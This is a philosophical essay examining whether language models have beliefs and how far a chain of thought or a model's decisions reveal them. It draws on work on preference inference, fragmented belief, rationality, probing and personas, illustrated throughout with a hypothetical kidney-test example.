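- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
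- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each combination needs only a few instructions beyond a description of the behaviour. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. An observer can also take a sensible explanation and reverse both parts, so that the agent has the opposite goals and always does the opposite of what would achieve them. The new explanation is barely longer and fits equally well. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that pursues its goals from one that has the opposite goals and consistently fails at them.

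These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to describe many biases in detail. The argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

The paper is about preferences, but its basic construction also works for beliefs. Whatever credence an observer attributes to the kidney model, there is some decision rule under which a model with that credence would order the test. Extending the paper's results about simplicity to beliefs would require a separate argument.

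### Which assumptions help?

Wilder accepts that any behaviour can look rational if an observer attributes strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. He concludes that the observer needs a normative standard, an account of what a rational agent ought to believe and do, though he doesn't expect any real agent to meet it perfectly. He thinks it is useful to attribute beliefs to an agent when it is coherent enough that its behaviour in one situation helps predict its behaviour in another, and he has begun to test language models for this coherence.

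Armstrong and Mindermann agree that observation isn't enough without such assumptions. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But they also disagree about what is rational. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the standard of rationality allows no errors, the kidney model's credence must be above 1/3, but if it allows occasional slips in arithmetic, 0.2 remains possible.

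An observer can also restrict the preferences the agent might have. If the doctor told the model to treat a missed case as exactly twice as bad as an unneeded test, and the model accepted those costs, that rules out the second explanation in the table but not the other two. Restricting preferences therefore helps only if the observer also restricts the mistakes the agent might make. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues that does this by assuming specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and then inferring their strength along with the person's preferences. Requiring the preferences to be simple doesn't help, because an agent that wants nothing has the simplest preferences.

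Observing more choices narrows the possible explanations if the agent is rational, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose the kidney model sees thousands of patients and orders the test whenever it writes a probability above 1/6. It might consider a missed case five times as bad as an unneeded test, or its credence might be twice the figure it writes. It might also believe the figures and the stated costs but use half the correct threshold. Each of these explanations would account for all its decisions.

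If the model writes that a patient has a 20% chance of having the disease, the observer could instead let it choose between two bets for the same prize. One pays if she has the disease, and the other pays if a die lands on 1 or 2 (a probability of 1/3). The model should bet on the disease if its credence is really 40%, and on the die if its credence is 20%. Medical consequences don't affect which bet is better, but the observer still has to assume that the model's mistakes about testing don't carry over to betting.

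Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent as well. They write two short programs for Alice. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above 0.5. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below 0.5. Anyone who read the program would know whether she wanted to win, as long as its labels meant what they appeared to mean. The numbers in a chain of thought are also labelled, one as the chance of disease and another as the relative harm of a mistake. If the kidney model used those numbers in the way it wrote, the best explanation of its decision is that it made an error.

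## Where do the two kinds of belief come apart in an imperfect reasoner?

Suppose an ideal reasoner handles the kidney case and writes down everything it relies on. Its credence that the patient has the disease is 0.4. It writes "40%", compares that with the threshold of one in three, and orders the test. Someone who reads the text will attribute a credence of 0.4 to it, and so will someone who sees only how its decisions change as the stakes vary. The premise belief and the inferred belief therefore coincide in an ideal reasoner.

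The belief stated in the text and the belief inferred from the decision differ for the model that wrote "20%" but made a decision that fits only a credence above 1/3. An observer who infers a belief from the decision has to assume that the model is rational, while a reader who takes it from the text has to assume that the text is faithful. Either assumption can hold when the other fails. If the model reasons badly from a credence of 0.2, the text still gives that figure as the premise, but the decision suggests a credence above 1/3, which the model never had.

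Models make mistakes, especially on hard problems, so inferring a model's beliefs from its decisions will often give the wrong answer, because the inference assumes the model is rational. This is the main argument for reading the model's premises instead. However, reading the premises also requires the model to be somewhat rational, as well as the text to be faithful.

### How rational must a reasoner be to have premises?

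A sentence doesn't become a premise just by coming before a conclusion. If the model had written "Paris is the capital of France" before it ordered the test, no reader would count that as a reason for ordering it, because the sentence has no intelligible connection with kidney disease.

Even a sentence that affects the decision may not be a premise. Suppose researchers replace "20%" with other figures and let the model continue. If it orders the test at 10%, 35% and 80% but not at 15%, 50% or 90%, the figure affects the decision, but not in the way a probability of disease should. It would be odd to say that the model relied on the claim that the chance was 20%. But if it orders the test at every figure above 15% and at none below, it is clearly using the figure as a probability and applying too low a threshold. Readers can recognise the premise in that case because the model's response to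 it is partly rational.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. Only something that can reason well or badly can take a faulty step in reasoning, so a reader who finds one in a chain of thought has already assumed that the model isn't arational.

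Still, reading a premise from someone's written reasoning requires assuming much less rationality than inferring a belief from their decision. Suppose a pupil has to work out 7 × 8 + 6. She writes that 7 × 8 is 54, adds 6 and answers 60. Her teacher can see that she relied on 54. The teacher has to assume that she can add, but not that she can multiply, and could reasonably reach the same conclusion if she had made a small mistake in the addition and answered 61. Someone who saw only the answer 60 and assumed that she never makes mistakes would have to conclude that she had been working on a different problem.

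### Four kinds of failure

A reasoner's text and decision can disagree for several reasons, and the reason determines whether the text or the decision is the better guide to its beliefs. One reason is that a premise influences the conclusion but doesn't appear in the text. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that black and white people are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous judgements are systematically racist. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) uses her as an example of a divided mind. When Juliet helps to choose a new office manager, the black applicants don't seem to her to be the most capable. If she wrote down her reasons, she might sincerely mention only experience and references. A reader would miss her bias, but someone who compared her decisions about many similar applicants could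 find it.

A premise without effect appears in the text as a reason but makes no difference to the conclusion. To turn a bicycle right, a rider typically starts by steering left. According to Elga and Rayo, all competent cyclists can do this, but most say the opposite when they explain how to ride. Their explanation plays no part in how they steer and leaves out the information they do use, so a premise without effect and an unstated premise can occur together. For both Juliet and the cyclists, behaviour is a better guide than speech to the beliefs they act on.

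When a reasoner makes a faulty step, its written reasoning is a better guide to its beliefs than what it does next. The kidney model may have slipped after writing "20%", much as the pupil could have slipped when she added 6. Weakness of will also makes it hard to infer beliefs from actions. A smoker believes that cigarettes will probably shorten her life, judges that it would be better to stop, and lights another. An observer who assumes that she acts rationally will infer that she doubts the danger or doesn't mind dying early, and may be wrong about both. A model could likewise write "I shouldn't order the test" and then order it. The model may not struggle with temptation, but inferring its beliefs from its action would fail in the same way.

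A reasoner can also use different premises in different contexts. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups but helps a police artist to draw a man with a fat, beardless face. An observer could correctly describe what she relies on with the artist and still be wrong about what she will do at the next line-up. She is confident both times, so it would be wrong to call her uncertain. Saying that she believes both things would leave out which belief she uses for which task, because it would be equally true of a witness who picked out beardless men and described a bearded one.

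Changing premises is sometimes reasonable. The organiser had a reason to plan lunch for twenty but refuse to bet that all twenty would come. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that people can take what they know as given in every practical decision. If so, the organiser was right to refuse the bet only because she didn't know that everyone would come. The witness has no such reason to assume a beard in one place and no beard in another.

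### Logical consequences and fragmented belief

People often fail to believe what follows from their beliefs, sometimes because they reason incorrectly but more often because they never draw the inference. An ideal reasoner's beliefs are closed under logical consequence, meaning that they include everything that follows from them. Standard decision theory also usually represents an agent as certain of every logical truth.

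*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives an example that shows how badly this can fit a real person. An associate of Professor Moriarty offers Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence about the weather is true. The sentence has three parts joined by "and", which simplify to "it is sunny", "it is not both windy and sunny" and "it is windy". The whole sentence therefore can't be true, but Watson can't see this at a glance.

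If Watson takes the bet, an observer who assumes that he maximises expected value will infer that his credence in the sentence is above 5/100, or 0.05. But the sentence is a contradiction, and an agent with coherent credences who knows what "and", "or" and "not" mean gives a contradiction a credence of 0. The observer therefore can't find any such credences that make the bet reasonable, although Watson clearly relied on the belief that the sentence might well be true.

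Elga and Rayo show that requiring people to recognise only obvious consequences doesn't solve the problem if each person has a single set of credences. Suppose A obviously entails B, B obviously entails C, and so on up to Z. Someone who respects each step must be at least as confident in B as in A, and so on along the chain, so they must be at least as confident in Z as in A. Many long proofs consist entirely of obvious steps, so anyone certain of the starting point would have to be certain of the theorem before seeing the proof.

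Elga and Rayo's alternative develops an idea from David Lewis in 1982 and Robert Stalnaker in 1984, that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments. In an example adapted from Lewis, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west whenever he walks to Leicester Square, and north to south whenever he goes by train. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an "access table", in which each row gives a type of situation and the information the person can use in it. In the version for credences, every row is coherent, and the person acts rationally if she maximises expected utility using the credences in the row that applies. Stalnaker had likewise said that each of a person's actions can follow from a coherent view of the world even if they don't all follow from the same one.

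The table can change as someone thinks. Instead of answering at once, Watson considers one part of the sentence at a time. At each step he notices something simple, such as that the first part is true exactly when it is sunny, and he can use this in later steps. By the end his credence in the whole sentence is 0, and he declines the bet. If writing works like this for a model, a chain of thought both reveals information the model was already using and makes more of its stored information available. The same model might therefore rely on different premises if it had to answer immediately.

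Fragmentation suggests another explanation of the kidney decision. The model might use a credence of 0.2 when it writes an estimate and 0.4 when it chooses a test. An observer could distinguish this from a slip by looking at more of its choices, since a model with a stable second credence should act as if the chance were 40% in other decisions about treatment. But this explains nothing if the observer adds a new row for every decision that doesn't fit. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this danger and say that the rows should be fine enough to account for as much rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They also don't think that access in one row is enough for belief. On their view, it is appropriate to say that someone believes a proposition when her table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with that belief.

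The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also finds fragmentation more promising than theories on which people give some credence to impossible situations. He says that when he overlooks that a chess move allows an easy checkmate, he fails to access information he already has. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach that explains limited access by how thinkers process their representations. The rival approach seems to fit a simple arithmetic slip better, since the reasoner may have a single stable credence and mishandle it.

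### Combining the text and the decision

Neither method is fully reliable, so an observer may want to use both the text and the decision as evidence. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) show how to infer an imperfect agent's beliefs from its actions. They simulate agents that forget things and act sensibly on the resulting false beliefs, like someone who searches the wrong room for her phone because she misremembers where she left it. The observer weights each possible state of an agent's memory by how likely the agent's actions would be in that state. In a maze task, observing fewer than 100 steps was enough to infer how forgetful the agents were. But the observer already knew how the maze worked and what general form the forgetting took, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model's faults.

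These figures are invented. Suppose the kidney model's credence is either high (0.4) or low (0.2), and the observer considers these equally likely. The model orders the test 95% of the time when its credence is high and 5% of the time when it is low. In 100 cases of each kind, it would order the test 95 times with a high credence and 5 times with a low one, so if the observer sees an order, the probability that the model's credence is high is 95%.

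Now suppose that half the time the model orders the test regardless of its credence, perhaps because the medical notes it learned from often end with a test. In 100 cases where its credence is high, it will order the test in 50 regardless and in 95% of the other 50, for a total of 97.5. In 100 cases where its credence is low, it will order the test in 50 regardless and in 5% of the other 50, for a total of 52.5. Given that it orders the test, the probability that its credence is high falls to 97.5 / (97.5 + 52.5), or 65%.

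The observer then reads "20%" in the text. Suppose the model writes this figure in 90% of cases when its credence is low and in 10% when it is high. Of the 97.5 orders with a high credence, 9.75 come with "20%", compared with 47.25 of the 52.5 with a low credence. The probability of a high credence is therefore 9.75 / 57, or about 17%. If the model never ordered tests regardless of its credence, the same text and decision would give about 68%. The observer's opinion of how rational the model is can therefore reverse the conclusion about its credence.

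These calculations also assume that a model with a given credence is as likely to order the test after writing "20%" as after writing anything else. That is unlikely to be true of a chain of thought, because the model uses the written figure as input when it produces its decision. Changing the figure may therefore change the decision, even if the credence was the same beforehand.

At the extreme, the model might decide entirely from the figure it has written. Its original credence would then affect the decision only by affecting the figure. Once the observer has read "20%", the order tells them nothing more about that credence, and its probability of being high is just what the text alone supports, which is 10%. In general, the observer needs to know how likely the model is to order the test given both its credence and what it wrote:

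| How the model decides | Chance of ordering after writing "20%", if credence is high | Chance of ordering after writing "20%", if credence is low | Probability that credence is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its credence, ignoring the text | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| As above, but it orders regardless on half of all occasions | 97.5% | 52.5% | 17% |
| Only from the written figure | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Treating a model's text and its decision as independent evidence is easiest to do by mistake when the two agree. Suppose the model writes "40%", which is nine times likelier if its credence is high, and orders the test. Someone who makes this mistake will multiply the odds of 9 from the figure by the odds of 19 from the order and conclude that the model's credence is 99.4% likely to be high. But if the model simply followed the figure it had written, the order adds no evidence and the correct probability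 is 90%. The same problem arises if the model settles on the order first and then writes a figure to suit it.

### Can a next-word predictor be rational at all?

All these calculations assume that the model's decisions reflect its credences at least some of the time. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that language models can't be fully coherent because of how they produce text. A rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, whereas a language model chooses words according to how likely they are to come next. Goldstein thinks these procedures differ in structure, so choosing words by their probability can't reliably imitate maximizing expected value.

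His main example has two events that can't both happen, such as the Reds winning the league and the Blues winning it. The model divides its probability among three views about their chances:

| View | Probability the model gives this view | Reds win | Blues win | Either wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent. But suppose someone asks about each column in a separate conversation, and the model always gives the most probable answer. It will answer 30% for the Reds and 40% for the Blues, because view 1 is the most probable of the three. It will also answer 30% for "either wins", because views 2 and 3 both include that figure and their combined probability is 0.6.

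If the model bets at these odds, it will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the Reds win, pay $40 for a similar ticket on the Blues, and sell a similar ticket on "either" for $30. It then loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views, giving 21% for the Reds, 25% for the Blues and 46% for either, and nobody could exploit her this way.

Goldstein makes the same argument about preferences. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking tea, coffee, juice, and 0.2 to each of three others: coffee, juice, tea; juice, tea, coffee; and juice, coffee, tea. Between two drinks, it will prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, each with a probability of 0.6. It would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink it started with. No set of credences and utilities fits such preferences, so a theorem like Savage's doesn't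 apply to them. Chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, which makes the inconsistency worse.

Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's probabilities respect the meanings of the questions, so that "yes" to one question is as likely as "no" to its opposite, and that the model spreads its probability over several answers. A model that put nearly all of its probability on "21%", "25%" and "46%" would avoid the losing bets. Goldstein replies that training discourages such extreme probabilities, because the text that models learn from is varied and developers penalise overconfident predictions. This is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but less so for a reasoning model, since rewarding correct answers can concentrate probability on one answer. A reasoning model can also write out the three views and average them before it answers. Randomness in its choice of words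 will still cause occasional inconsistencies, so such a model may never be ideally rational, but that is a very strict standard.

Goldstein accepts that occasional inconsistency doesn't rule out beliefs. He imagines an organism that chooses the best option 95% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, and he thinks the best explanation of its behaviour is that it more or less maximises expected utility. He denies that language models are like this, because their token probabilities already explain what they write. But a chess computer's code also explains its moves, and we can still predict them using Dennett's intentional stance. How often models are incoherent in practice seems more important, and Goldstein leaves that to future research.

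Goldstein also considers whether a model could have coherent credences that its answers fail to express. Hofweber and colleagues derive a model's credence in a proposition from the probability it gives to answering "yes" rather than "no". Goldstein objects that beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to produce actions, whereas these probabilities produce words without any desires. He adds that even philosophers who think of beliefs as internal representations expect them to lead to mostly logical reasoning.

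For a chain of thought, the most important limit on Goldstein's argument is that it applies only to questions asked in separate conversations. Goldstein accepts that a model may be coherent if it can read its earlier answers. If it has written 30% for the Reds and 40% for the Blues, it can add them and write 70% for either. His argument therefore counts against combining decisions from many conversations to infer one set of credences, but not against reading the premises of a single chain of thought. It does limit how far those premises can be generalised, because a model may write 30% for the Reds and reason carefully from that figure, then write 10% on another attempt and reason just as carefully from that.

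## Does a language model have beliefs for its reasoning to reveal?

When we say that the kidney model relied on a 20% chance of disease, we assume that it can rely on propositions. Philosophers disagree about whether language models can, partly because they disagree about what a belief is.

### Beliefs as explanations of behaviour

According to interpretationism, which developed from the work of Davidson and Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to language models. They discuss how a model can make up a name for something new and use the name to refer to it. If a model only passed on what people have written, as a printing press does, its new sentences could still inherit their meaning from human text,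 but the new name could not, because no human writer gave it a meaning. If the model has beliefs and intentions, there is a simple explanation, which is that it intends the name to refer to that thing.

The usual objection to interpretationism is that it makes beliefs too easy to have. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures might have beliefs on this view, since it doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent. Their position is consistent, but it makes the claim that a model has beliefs less informative. Another difficulty, shown by the kidney case, is that interpretationism gives no reason to prefer one of several equally good explanations of the model's decision.

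In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if an observer can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. Quasi-beliefs can help explain behaviour whether or not they are real beliefs, so we can postpone the argument over whether models have real beliefs. If a model quasi-believes that a certain answer would be the most helpful and quasi-desires to be helpful, it will tend to give that answer.

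Congdon (2025) replies in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that even ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, could have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. He thinks the difference between ELIZA and a modern model isn't just one of degree, so philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real beliefs. Another objection is that models behave too inconsistently for this kind of interpretation. Chalmers answers that a core of consistent behaviour is enough and that current models have one. But it is unclear whether the kidney decision, which doesn't fit the figure the model wrote, belongs to that core.

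Eric Schwitzgebel, who devised the example of Juliet, thinks that to believe something is to have enough of a characteristic pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will tend to look there when she wants some, say yes if a guest asks for it, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. People can have part of the pattern, as Juliet does, and then there may be no simple answer to whether they have the belief. This account suits language models, which often act on a proposition in one context and not in another.

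However, a model may not feel surprise or anything else. Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified concept, "belief*", which Chalmers (2025) describes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* as a way to avoid questions about consciousness. Critics of dispositional views also object that a list of dispositions doesn't explain what produces them. Telling a doctor that the model tends to order tests for such patients does little to explain why it ordered the test.

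### Beliefs as internal representations

On a representational view, a belief is an internal state that stands for a way the world might be and helps guide what the system does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations according to several leading theories. Depending on the theory, a representation must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, or result from a selection process such as evolution or training.

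Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In later experiments, researchers changed the activations so that they represented one square differently. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the information as well as storing it.

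*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes further work suggesting that Othello-GPT tracks the board with many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than with a single, consistent procedure. So even a successful probe may make a model's representations look simpler and more consistent than they are.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that models have beliefs. They think a belief must also combine with desires to produce fairly stable actions. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they might meet this condition, but the evidence is inconclusive. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object more generally that current methods of matching internal states to beliefs are too fragile, and argue that researchers should start from behaviour.

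### The sceptical case

In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth about many things because this helped them survive and reproduce. A model might also track the truth because this helps it predict text. Millière and Buckner add that later training rewards models for more than prediction. These replies show only that Shanahan's argument doesn't rule out beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to finding that models have none.

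Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they come from something with the right intentions, which language models lack. If they are right, a model that writes "the chance of kidney disease is about 20%" hasn't stated anything. Interpretationists would reject the claim that models lack such intentions.

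Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating a reasoning model's intermediate tokens as thoughts. When someone works through a proof on paper, each line is an important input to the next. According to Millière and Buckner, Kambhampati's group found that this needn't be true of a model. Whether the text is valid can have little to do with whether the answer is correct, and models sometimes perform better after training on invalid or nonsensical text. But a model that can learn to use nonsensical text may still use the meaning of text that makes sense.

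### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a way to make the dispute more testable, and begin by explaining why methods for measuring people's beliefs work badly on language models. An experimenter can encourage a person to report her real credence by paying her according to the Brier score. If she reports x, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. With a credence of 0.2, she expects 84 cents if she reports 0.2 but only 80 cents if she reports 0.4. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money. The same doubt applies when a model is asked to choose between a bet on kidney disease and a bet on a die.

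However, researchers who have a model's parameters can see and change every number inside it, and can restart it from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely. They give four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to some degree. The tests in the table's last column are invented.

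| Criterion | What it requires | A test in the kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth | It usually indicates a higher chance of disease for patients who have it |
| Coherence | Related claims get consistent values | If "she has the disease" gets 0.2, "she doesn't have it" gets about 0.8 |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects | A probe that works for kidney disease also works for geography |
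| Use | The model uses the state to produce its output | Raising the value from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the model more likely to order the test |

A probe can be accurate by detecting something that merely tends to accompany truth, so accuracy alone isn't enough. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier methods on LLaMA 30b, an older open-weight model, and found that the methods failed to generalise in basic ways. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance when the researchers added "not" to the kind of statements used for training. The probes may have learned to recognise simple positive sentences like those on Wikipedia.

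Whether a model uses a internal state matters most in identifying the beliefs it acts on. The kidney model might compute an accurate and coherent probability of disease but recommend a test only because it tends to end medical notes with one. A probe would read the probability correctly even though the model hadn't relied on it. To find out whether the model relies on an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the decision changes in a way that makes sense.

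*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes such a test, which used probes to read whether a model internally treated its own answer as correct. The readings predicted whether the model would take the answer back, even when they didn't match the truth. Altering the activations to change this internal judgement also changed whether the model took the answer back. The judgement looks more like a belief than a record of the facts, because when it was mistaken it had the effects one would expect of a mistaken belief.

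Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026). They trained linear probes, which draw a straight boundary between activations for true and false statements, and applied them to the vectors that pass between blocks and to single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module. They also used controls, which generally check that a probe isn't creating the patterns it finds.

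In large models, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well, and the models' behaviour changed reliably when their activations were pushed in the direction the probes had found. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across topics, and the results were particularly encouraging for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

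This is better evidence than the early probes provided, especially that models use what the probes detect. But artificially pushing a model's activations along a direction shows that its behaviour can depend on that direction, not that the model relied on it without the intervention. Because the coherence is moderate, it is also risky to treat a probe's reading as a precise credence.

### Recording a system's attitudes

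Chalmers proposes a broader programme, which he calls propositional interpretability, to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and credences. He thinks it isn't enough to know which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system could have it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

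Chalmers suggests "thought logging" as a long-term goal, which would mean recording a system's most relevant attitudes over time. He allows for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat, for instance, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

He assesses chain-of-thought methods alongside other existing approaches, including probes and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that often resemble concepts. A chain of thought is attractive for thought logging because it already consists of sentences in order, whereas using a separate probe for each proposition would require researchers to know in advance what to look for. But a supposition can look just like a belief in writing, and the log would also be wrong wherever the text was unfaithful.

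Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he places active attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the parameters learned during training. A chain of thought could at best record active judgements, and a reader would have to infer the dispositional beliefs behind them.

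### Whose belief would it be?

A model can represent a belief without holding it. Anthropic gives the example of a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued before it was trained as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent both what Linda believes and what is true in the story. A probe that found "David will help Linda" in the model's activations might have found Linda's belief rather than the model's own.

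The assistant that users talk to may also be a character. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and the philosopher Patrick Butlin consider what a model's mental states would belong to, if it had any. One candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware runs it. They argue that attention links later tokens to earlier ones, providing connections something like those within a mind. They also consider two views in which the states belong to a character, or persona, either in one conversation or across the model's conversations.

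Chalmers likewise thinks that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Simon, a commenter on pauldfr's newsletter, thinks that much talk of personas comes from looking for one set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation may have its own. The kidney example partly supports him. The patient appears only in the doctor's message, so the weights that every conversation shares can't already contain a belief about her, though they could contain a general belief about how often such results indicate kidney disease.

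Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a truth probe's reading for a sentence can depend partly on related sentences before it. A high reading may therefore mean "true given what this conversation says".

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that the character exists outside the user's mind. He points out that several models may help to produce one character in one conversation (described in Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, 2026). This objection is weaker when one model writes the whole chain of thought, but even then the persona may change. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) tracked how closely the activations of four open-weight models matched various personas as the models reasoned, and found that these changing matches helped to predict whether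 the answer was correct. This counts against assuming that every line comes from the same fixed character, though it doesn't show that several believers were at work.

### How each position would read the text

For an interpretationist, the model has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour as a whole. Writing "20%" is part of that behaviour, as is ordering the test, and has no special authority. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs are attributed in the same way. On Schwitzgebel's view, the sentence shows one disposition out of many, so a reader would want to know whether the model also uses 20% when it advises the patient or plans her treatment. If it uses 20% for some purposes and 40% for others, it may have no single credence.

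On a representational view, a sentence in the chain of thought is evidence about a state inside the model, and it could be wrong even if it fits everything the model does. To be sure, researchers would have to find that state and change it. If the belief might be specific to one conversation, they would also have to repeat the test in others before claiming that the model generally holds it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who consider a language model's outputs meaningless, still allow that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats the meaning of a chatbot's words as a useful fiction and connects this with how people learn from scientific instruments. A thermometer doesn't believe that it is 15 degrees outside, but people can check whether its reading is accurate and what causes it.

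A sceptic can investigate the kidney model in the same way. Suppose researchers change the written figure and find that the model orders the test when the figure is above 15% and not otherwise. She can accept that the figure controls the decision much as a probability would, and use this to predict what the model will do next. She can also say that a person who reasoned from these words to this decision would be making a mistake, without saying that the model made one.

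## Which propositions does the text show to be treated as settled?

A reasoner treats a proposition as settled in a piece of reasoning when it relies on the proposition without questioning, checking or hedging it. Even someone who doubts that language models have beliefs can ask which propositions a model treats this way in its chain of thought. Answering that question requires both reading the text closely and changing it to see what the model does next.

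### Reading a chain of thought

A reader can proceed in three steps:

1. Decide how the model puts each sentence forward. It might be an assertion, a supposition, a hedged claim, an open question or a report of what somebody else thinks.
2. Follow each asserted proposition through the rest of the text, and note whether the model checks it, reopens it, builds on it or never mentions it again.
3. Work out what the conclusion needs, and list whatever the text leaves out.

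In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that people present themselves as believing what they assert, but not what they merely read aloud. A reader can therefore test whether a line presents a claim as the writer's own belief by adding "but I don't believe that" and seeing whether the result is absurd. It is absurd after "The chance of kidney disease is about 20%", but not after "The doctor puts the chance at 20%".

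This test identifies what a sentence would commit a human writer to. Zheng and colleagues found that language models respond to the same distinction. They told 12 models that a speaker, Robin, had said a sentence like Moore's, and asked whether what she said made sense. The models said yes more often when Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. But the models' reasoning suggested that they were applying a rule they remembered about the paradox, so the result doesn't show that a model believes what it asserts in its own chain of thought.

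A hedge like "probably" can be part of a premise. If a model writes "she probably doesn't have kidney disease" and later "since she doesn't have kidney disease", it has dropped the hedge and is using a stronger premise.

A question from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) illustrates the second step: how many binary digits does the base-16 number 66666 have? The model starts from the fact that four binary digits can represent any base-16 digit, so it works toward the answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. A reader who stopped at 20 would conclude that the model treated "each 6 needs four digits" as settled. If the model then wrote "wait" and converted the number another way, it would have reopened that premise, and the reader should remove it from the list of settled propositions.

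Nothing like this happens in the kidney example:

| Sentence | How the model puts it forward | What the model does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Her results are mostly normal. | An assertion that allows for some abnormal results | It may use this to estimate the chance of disease, but no word such as "so" connects the two |
| The chance of kidney disease is about 20%. | An assertion about a probability, with a rough figure | It doesn't check the figure, and seems to weigh it against the costs |
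| Missing a case is twice as bad as ordering an unneeded test. | An assertion about costs | It doesn't check this, and seems to use it in the decision |
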